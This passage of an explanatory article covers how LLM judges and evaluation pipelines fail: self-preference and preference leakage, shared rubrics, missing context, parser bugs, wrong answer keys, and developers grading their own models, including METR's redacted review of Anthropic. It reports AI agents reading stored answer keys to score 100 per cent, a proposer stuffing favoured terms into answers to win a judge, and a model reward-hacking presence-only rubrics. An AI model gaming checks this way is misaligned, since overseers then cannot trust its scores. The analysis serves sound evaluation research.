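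Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results show that each judge rates its own answers higher than the panel does, but not which is right. A judge's higher scores could in principle reflect real merit that the other seven don't detect, but this is unlikely to be true of all eight.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models to see whether the more capable ones are fairer judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each model's answers to 100 everyday tasks a score out of ten, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It judged every pair in both orders, and only a choice that stayed the same counted as a firm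 preference. The bias score was the share of cases in which the model firmly chose its own answer, minus a baseline, which was the share in which it firmly chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74 per cent of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent.

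To measure judging ability, Yang and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80 per cent of the time. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three fell in between. So capable judges are not necessarily neutral. There is only weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' further suggestion that capability makes the bias worse. Across all 20 models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.17 between judging ability and self-preference, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

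The two scoring models' preferences determine which answers count as equal in quality. In 80 per cent of deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the models on whether two answers were equal. The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. It includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer designated once, so a judge that always prefers bullet points will choose the designated answer half the time, as would a judge with any other consistent preference. The subtraction corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but a judge that prefers bullet points in anyone's answers, and also writes them, will still appear to favour itself.

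### Familiar text and recognised text

This preference might come from familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of one), and it tends to assign high probability to text it has written. If graders reward text to which they assign high probability, they will favour their own output and that of similar models, even without identifying the author.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour related models in four open-weight families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge assessed a relative's answers alongside those of other families, but never its own. The researchers compared the support each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three judges. Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Comparing each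 judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

On average, the judges gave each token in a related model's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent. Shared training could make a text both more probable and more highly rated, so they do not claim that familiarity causes 61 per cent of the bias. Testing for causation would require an experiment that varies a text's probability while keeping its quality the same.

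The other leading explanation is that judges recognise their own work. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4, without special training, could pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 per cent, and their self-preference rose with their recognition. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship. Panickssery and colleagues cautioned that the correlation does not prove a cause. The control by Roytburg and colleagues weakens the case further, since the ordinary GPT models showed no excess preference on the same kind of summaries.

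*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the cause of any bias that remains after such controls as still contested. Recognition is not necessary for the bias, because judges also favour models whose work they cannot identify.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model from another company if that model learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies each of two small base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, with one copy for each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against each other on two benchmarks.

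The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60 per cent of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. The score is the average of this 20 per cent and the percentage calculated in the same way for Gemini's student.

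For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent with the Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with the Qwen ones. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4 and 21.9 per cent respectively, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1 and 1.7 per cent. A score near zero shows only that two judges agreed about the students, which could happen if they had similar preferences. Every large score involves Gemini, so these results may partly reflect how Gemini differs from the other two.

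Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family. To test descent, they used a student trained on the judge's text to write the training data for a new student. All the scores below come from Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

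| Relation between judge and data generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was stronger when one model descended from another than when the two only belonged to the same family, and an extra generation of models hardly weakened it. The score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent when the large models supplied only preferences between pairs of answers for training, and the effect disappeared when the student only saw a few examples in its prompt. Mathematical questions produced the least leakage.

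The judges did not seem to recognise the answers they were favouring. When asked to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as chance or worse. The answers did carry traces of their origin, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82 per cent of the time.

Preference leakage is a more serious problem for a loop than a fixed bias toward one model, which cancels out when the grader compares two versions of that model. Li and colleagues found that the leakage score rose with the proportion of the related model's text in the training data, with no threshold below which the leakage vanished. A loop that trains each new version on more text from its own grader could therefore increase the grader's bias a little in every round, and the development score would rise with it.

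### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training data in preference leakage consists of answers to ordinary prompts, so it can carry a style. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass between models through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Researchers have seen this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and small Qwen and Gemma models when the teacher and student shared a base model.

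If a trait can pass through numbers, a developer who reads or filters synthetic data may not find what it transmits. A candidate and a grader built on the same base model could therefore come to share a trait that neither their prompts nor their visible training data would reveal. The experiments show a student acquiring a teacher's trait, but they included no grader, so they do not show that a judge overrates such a student or misses its errors. A direct test would train a student on number sequences generated by a judge, then check whether that judge scored the student's essays higher than other judges did.

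It is also unclear how general the effect is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, models trained in other ways may not show the effect.

### Hiding names, rewriting text and changing provider

Hiding the author's name removes only the judge's reaction to the name, which is inconsistent and often small. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries from one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to preferring the summary labelled with its own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or with Llama 2. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four judges scored cybersecurity plans under swapped labels, and the average shift towards their own label was zero. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference was slightly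 lower when the names were shown, at 1.15 places compared with 1.24 when they were hidden.

Li and colleagues used a separate model to rewrite the students' answers, keeping the content but removing some of the familiar style. The score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent for Llama and Gemini. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing did not help, but adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut the bias by more than half.

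Rewriting answers to reduce self-preference can instead increase it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But when the judge itself paraphrased the competing answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it preferred its own wrong answers more often than before. The study's explanation is that once the answers no longer differed in style, the judge chose the one whose content it agreed with. The remaining preference is closer to a correlated error, which a rewrite cannot remove without changing what the answer says.

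If the judge comes from a different provider than the candidate model, it cannot favour its own output and usually will not favour a related model's. The change may also help with other weaknesses. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked the verdicts of a Qwen judge that had received misleading cues, and a checker from another family did better than a Qwen checker on three of the four kinds of cue. But changing provider does not remove errors that models from different companies share. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for grading, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias.

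You also can't tell from the provider's name who wrote a candidate's training data. In the main preference leakage experiment, the students were built on models from Mistral and Alibaba, and the judges came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A rule that only required the judge and candidate to come from different companies would have allowed all of those comparisons.

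## Shared prompts, missing context, common tools and wrong labels

A developer who replaces a judge with one from another company usually changes only the model. The rubric, documents, verdict parser and answer key stay the same, and a fault in any of them can make two unrelated models fail together. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, groups of programs with the same failures included work by different companies' agents and in different programming languages, but all the programs shared a specification.

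### One rubric for several judges

A rubric breaks a general idea of quality into written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares five judges given the same criteria. Three were ordinary language models, and two, Jev and the Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The test covered about 5,000 judgements that already had human verdicts. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three vendors also made these errors.

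The rubric may have caused some of the errors. On criteria with graded levels, the human raters had followed each dataset's original instructions, while the models read versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. On a set of learners' essays, Jev gave the same mark as the human raters only 13 per cent of the time, and the language models did so 14 to 30 per cent of the time. A single human rater matched the others 51 per cent of the time. Perhaps the raters forgave small slips in otherwise clear essays, a convention that no criterion mentioned. But the Decider read the same text and matched the human mark 47 per cent of the time, so the wording did not cause every model to make the error. A new judge can help if it has learned the missing convention elsewhere. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot tell whether unstated conventions or shared training caused the overlap.

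A more direct test is to remove the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria (the rubric). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, these three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

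The likely reason is the rubrics' criteria. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent depended on whether the content was true or on leaving something out. A judge could apply such a rubric flawlessly and still prefer a longer answer with more mistakes. Training with a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95, but it could not add penalties that the rubric lacked.

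A second rubric can have the same gap. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, 76 per cent of the weight also goes to criteria that reward the presence of content. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of its run, so an audit using that benchmark would have confirmed the gain. The judges without a rubric are not authoritative either, since they are language models too and may favour shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training condition only once and did not test whether changing the rubric's weights would close the gap.

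Preventing errors that come from a shared rubric requires different instructions, ideally written by someone who starts from the purpose of the task and has not seen the first rubric. Comparing whole answers without a rubric is a check that takes less work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that a model cannot rely on a fixed template. This should make the written criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

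### Missing context

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what happens when a judge lacks the material that an answer depends on. In one example, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give a cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but the same judge flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

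A more intelligent judge would not have done much better, because knowing a lot about building costs does not reveal what the three passages contained. If they had contained no price, the same reply would have been correct, and a judge that sees only the reply cannot tell which case it is in. If it accepts the reply with probability p, it is wrong with probability p when the passages give a price and 1 − p when they do not. Over equal numbers of both cases, it is wrong half the time, whatever p is.

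Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets to compare judges with and without the source material, keeping each judge and its prompt the same. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 56.5 and 58.7 per cent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 per cent with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but the worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by nearly 19 points. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to establish a limit on what any judge could infer.

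They then had a small model revise its own answers after reading the judge's report. A separate automatic check scored the result, so the judge never graded its own advice. The uninformed judge lacked different information in each of the three datasets. For instruction following, it saw the response but not the instruction. For question answering, it saw the question and the answer but not the source knowledge, and for arithmetic, it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

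| Share correct | Instruction following (IFEval) | Question answering (HaluEval) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checker's own report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The damage was clearest in instruction following, which is scored on individual requirements, such as a word limit. With feedback from the uninformed judge, the system fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 it had already met. When only asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the rest broke as a side effect of other edits. On a subset that went through three rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1 to 73.1, then 70.6, then 68.3 per cent.

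The other two datasets give weaker evidence. The loss in question answering was distinguishable from zero but about the same as the loss from asking for a revision with no feedback, and the loss in arithmetic was within noise. Hiding the entire instruction is also harsher than most real setups. In a follow-up, the judge received the user's request without its detailed requirements, as if those were in a separate system prompt, and the score still fell by 8 points.

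Kumar and colleagues also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Gemini. Without the material, Haiku's feedback lowered scores on all three datasets, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points, though the last figure was again within noise. With the material, it raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, while Gemini's feedback had produced small gains on two datasets and a small loss on the third. So the choice of judge mattered a good deal, but only when the judge had something to check the answers against. This comparison was exploratory. Of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues wrote down beforehand and tested, only 32 met their numerical thresholds, and the contrast between informed and uninformed judges is better supported than the theory behind it.

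In these loops, the judge lacked the material but the model revising the answers still had it, so the experiment does not directly test a gap that candidate and judge share. When a separate experiment removed the source knowledge from the model answering the questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 93 to 32 per cent and Haiku's from 95 to 45 per cent. If both candidate and judge lacked the knowledge, the candidate would give many more wrong answers and the judge would have trouble noticing them.

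A false document could be worse than a missing one. When the document supplied as "knowledge" contained a plausible wrong answer, the two models answered only 36 and 33 per cent of questions correctly. A judge that checked their answers against the same document would presumably approve the errors and cite the document as evidence. Wang's robot harness created a similar problem by giving the agents and the grader the same incorrect information about the robot's reach.

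The remedy for missing material is to supply it, and a judge may need only a little. In one test, a judge given the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the source, kept 98 per cent of its ability to find errors. Adding a reference summary can do harm, however. When the judge of a news summary had both the article and a correct summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70 per cent of the correct sentences, compared with 31 per cent when it had only the article. It apparently treated anything absent from the other summary as unsupported. If the source itself is false, the grader needs separately obtained evidence.

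### Code between the answer and the score

Even a correct judgement has to pass through software before it becomes a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) took one fixed set of a model's answers to 1,319 arithmetic problems and extracted the final number in three ways. Accuracy was 90.4 per cent when the method took the last number in each answer, 87.9 per cent when it looked for a number after a particular marker, and 54.6 per cent when it looked for certain phrases or equals signs. A loop that used the third method could gain tens of percentage points by changing how the model presents its answers, without any change in its arithmetic.

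The way scoring code treats unreadable answers can lead more directly to capture. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity task in which the code left unreadable answers out of the average. Counting them as the worst possible answers lowered the affected models' scores by a median of 55.9 points. Under the original rule, a candidate could raise its average by returning nonsense on the hard cases. *Position* (2026) describes a harness in which a default value in one program hid the verdict from another, and the harness recorded every failed script as a success.

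Wahi's empty prompt passed in much the same way, because the parser gave every unreadable reply a 3. The opposite error also occurred in Wahi's loops. After one prompt change, the candidate returned correct classifications as a list, and the scoring script crashed because it expected a single object. Depending on the harness, such a crash either stopped the whole run or gave a sound change a score of zero. Using another model would not have fixed either error, because the same parser would still have turned unreadable replies into 3s and rejected lists.

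Replacing scoring code with a model does sometimes improve grading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the apparent errors of leading models on six benchmarks. One benchmark's rule-based grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On PRISM-Physics, where such grader errors were the main problem, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 13.0 to 94.6 per cent after the researchers removed 26 flawed questions out of 100 and switched to a language-model judge. The switch helped because it replaced the faulty comparison of formulas.

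Developers can find many of these faults by scoring answers whose quality they already know. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) scored a benchmark's own correct solutions with a widely used evaluation harness, and the result of only about 70 per cent exposed a parsing bug. Correct answers can reveal only wrongful rejections, so developers also have to submit blank, broken and wrong answers to find wrongful acceptances. A few blank answers would have exposed the default of 3. A second, separately written parser also helps. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a fallback rule for extracting multiple-choice answers caused errors of 32 to 41 points, which the main parser avoided by accepting only letters that were valid options.

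A candidate's environment can also corrupt a score that every judge would endorse. Wahi's agents found stored answer keys, and agents with access to them always scored 100 per cent across six suites. In a clean environment, which had no stored answers and no tools for reading files, scores ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent. The inflated scores were discovered because one suite happened to include a case that no candidate could pass without cheating.

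### Wrong reference answers

One of Wahi's labels was wrong because of a default value. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels looked for a particular string and, if it was missing, marked the contract as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules. One such contract lacked required tax clauses. The candidate correctly pointed this out, but the judge compared its answer with the label and marked it wrong. A more accurate judge would have done the same, because it would also have followed the label. The proposer then deleted the tax rules from the candidate's prompt to fix the supposed mistake. The bad label would have lowered the score by one point in a single evaluation, but in the loop it removed correct rules that would have applied to every later contract.

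A reference can also be correct but too narrow. In another of Wahi's suites, a judge compared the candidate's explanations with reviewers' written reasons and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The proposer added a preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the candidate was no more precise at finding defects. This is the only one of Wahi's cases where a different judge might well have helped, but Wahi could not test this because all the agents and judges came from a single model family. Accepting several differently worded reasons for each defect would also have weakened the reward for using particular words.

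These examples come from one engineer's field report. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and each pass rate came from a single run. In the code-quality suite, people had rated only 15 of the 54 codebases. A model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39, and Wahi admits that this is the arrangement the paper argues against. The examples show that each failure can happen, but not how often.

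Published benchmarks contain similar errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax benchmark whose reference program ignored an instruction that a certain amount could not fall below zero. Restoring that rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In a second benchmark, about what property a debtor can keep, a reference answer exceeded the maximum that the benchmark had calculated. The second benchmark also includes such calculated values in later tasks as steps already solved, so one mistake can enter both the question and the answer key.

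The physics audit indicates how much faulty questions and answer keys can affect scores. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, experts repaired 29 questions or reference answers and dropped one question. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent, and the grading method cannot explain the rise because it stayed the same. On four of the other benchmarks, however, Ansari, Sun and colleagues checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. If the model made the same mistake as the key, its answer counted as correct and no expert checked it, so these checks missed the errors most likely to survive in a loop.

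Checking for disagreement between strong models and the key has the same weakness. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for wrong labels, including some that newer benchmarks had copied from older ones. For each question, they modelled the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the key as

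P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the rate of agreement at very low ability. The last term, d, is the rate that an arbitrarily strong model would reach. Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, agreement falls as ability rises, which suggests that the key is wrong.

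GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95 per cent of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious had wrong labels. That check is not independent of the models that flagged the questions. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct label as wrong, and it will miss a wrong label that reflects the same misconception.

A replacement judge may have learned the benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78 per cent of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have seen the same data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. To find errors that the answer key shares with the models, people have to work out the answers again from the original sources for a random sample of questions,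 including some where the key and the models already agree.

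## Developers who grade their own models

Checking an answer key against the original sources takes skilled work, and a developer has more reason to check the answers marked wrong than those marked right. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 40 wrong labels. Half of them mark a model's right answers wrong and half mark its wrong answers right, so the errors cancel out and the model's score of 80 per cent is correct. If the developer goes through only the failures and fixes the 20 labels that lowered the score, it rises to 82 per cent, which is two percentage points too high even though every correction was justified.

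In a self-improvement loop, developers choose the grader, decide when to repair it and report the results. They are best placed to find its errors but have nothing to gain from finding them, so the errors can survive even if nobody lies and the model and its grader share no training data, prompts or tools.

### Regulatory capture

Economists call a similar problem regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance by persuading the state to keep out competitors. A regulated industry has much at stake in each decision, while most people have too little at stake to pay attention. Later writers added that regulators often depend on the firms they regulate for information and future jobs.

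The comparison with AI holds when the graded party supplies the evaluator's information, funding or staff. A developer that grades its own models supplies all three. An outside evaluator that takes no money from the developer may still need its permission to see an unreleased model. This dependence is close to what Dave and colleagues mean by evaluator capture.

The comparison fails for a model judge, which has no career to protect. A developer can replace such a judge rather than try to influence it. If two judges disagree about a new version of a model, the developer can keep the one that scores the new version higher and regard this as an ordinary engineering decision. The incentive acts on the people who select the judge, and it would exist even if the judge didn't tend to favour its own provider's models.

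### Choosing which results to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on blinded comparisons. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one, and how the site turns these votes into ratings. Hiding the names prevents users from voting for a brand, but the developers still know which entries are theirs.

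*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of providers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The study's experiment on the real site found that entering several variants could give a provider an advantage even if the models were identical or nearly so.

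LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation was flawed. It compared the argument to assuming that all basketball players are equally good and concluding that the best shooter was lucky. It also said that it publishes a score only for the version a provider releases, and it disputed some of the study's figures.

The reply is partly right. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. If chance in the voting accounts for a standard deviation of 10 points, picking the best of ten copies of one model would gain only about 15 points. Most of the simulated 100 would then have to come from real differences between the variants, and that part of the gain is legitimate if the provider releases its best variant.

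However, "best" here means best at winning votes on this site. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. A provider that picks one of 27 variants by its Arena score is running a short self-improvement loop with the voters as the grader. New votes after release will correct for luck, but not for any style that voters overrate.

### Training for a known set of tasks

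A developer can also raise its model's score by concentrating on whatever an evaluator is known to test. This doesn't require test items to leak into the training data. If a benchmark covers only mathematics and English law, a developer can make its model better at both while neglecting everything else.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then chooses the model it expects to get the highest published score. The evaluator instead wants the highest average performance over all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by their importance. But it knows only some of those tasks, and the developer may know others.

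If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer's best response is to train for those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably prevent this, because the list could always omit a task on which the resulting model does worse than society would want.

One remedy is to draw a task at random after the developer has committed to a model. The developer doesn't know which tasks are in the evaluator's pool, so it has to train for everything it thinks might be there, which may include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. An evaluator can therefore get the developer to use more of its own knowledge by revealing less about the pool.

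The guarantee depends on what the developer expects. Let μ be the distribution of tasks that matter to society and π the distribution that the developer expects in the test. The loss to society is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task, and TV is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose four tasks matter equally and the developer expects only three of them, with equal probability. TV is then 0.25 and the bound is B. But the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee is already empty when the developer overlooks one task in four.

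Repeated testing causes a further problem, because the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. If the developer's expectations start out correct, the bound on the loss after t rounds of k tasks each is

4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks in the whole universe. With 400 tasks and four drawn per round, this guarantee becomes empty after 34 rounds. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier, since the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

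New questions on the same subjects don't solve this, because the developer is learning the mix of subjects. The evaluator has to find out what it has neglected, for example from users' reports of failures, and change the mix. In the model, each round of correction multiplies the main part of the long-run bound by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rate of correction. At ρ = 0.1, about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. By then the developer may know exactly what the evaluator tends to test, but training for the test has become nearly the same as training for what society needs. Some error remains because the evaluator discovers its gaps partly by chance.

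Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation based on questions from MMLU-Pro, in which the evaluator could initially test only four of eight skills. The loss grew over the rounds without correction, but with correction it rose at first and then fell. The simulation uses the theory's own assumptions, so it can't show how quickly real evaluators would find their gaps. Real evaluators may be slow to do so. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, the Stanford leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

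The order of moves also matters. In the model, the developer commits before the evaluator draws the tasks, but a provider that privately tests 27 variants commits after seeing the results. A developer that grades its own models has a more basic problem, because it already knows which tasks it will test.

### METR at Anthropic

The most detailed recent check of a developer's claims by an outside evaluator is METR's study of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit, carried out the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

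METR took no payment. Donations fund it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use), which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR also uses access and tokens from AI companies for its other research and engineering, so a company could harm that work by withdrawing them, even though it pays no fee.

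Anthropic provided internal benchmark scores, training compute figures, staff surveys and records of AI use. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, did analysis and gave feedback throughout. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval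 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic, the developer being graded, thus supplied both the data and the main measure. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

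Readers have little basis for choosing between such explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow further progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that they also included most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state which of them depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

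Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

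That is a serious reason, but a company would also give it if the details were merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, but a second evaluator with the same access could check without the company publishing anything more.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely.

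In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

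METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. The report's wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

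It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A lower figure postponed its safety commitments, while a higher one might have appealed to investors, since the company was preparing to go public. Nothing published shows that either motive influenced the wording. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

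METR has disagreed with Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. This disagreement is some evidence against capture, but METR might have been harsher if it had not needed access again.

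### In-house grading and outside audits

In-house graders are much faster than outside auditors. METR needed 11 weeks for a single assessment, so no outside auditor could have judged each of the hundreds of proposals in Wang's robotics loop. Company staff also understand the data better. METR changed its view of what might limit further progress several times as it received more detailed information, so an evaluator with less access could easily have stopped at one of the earlier views.

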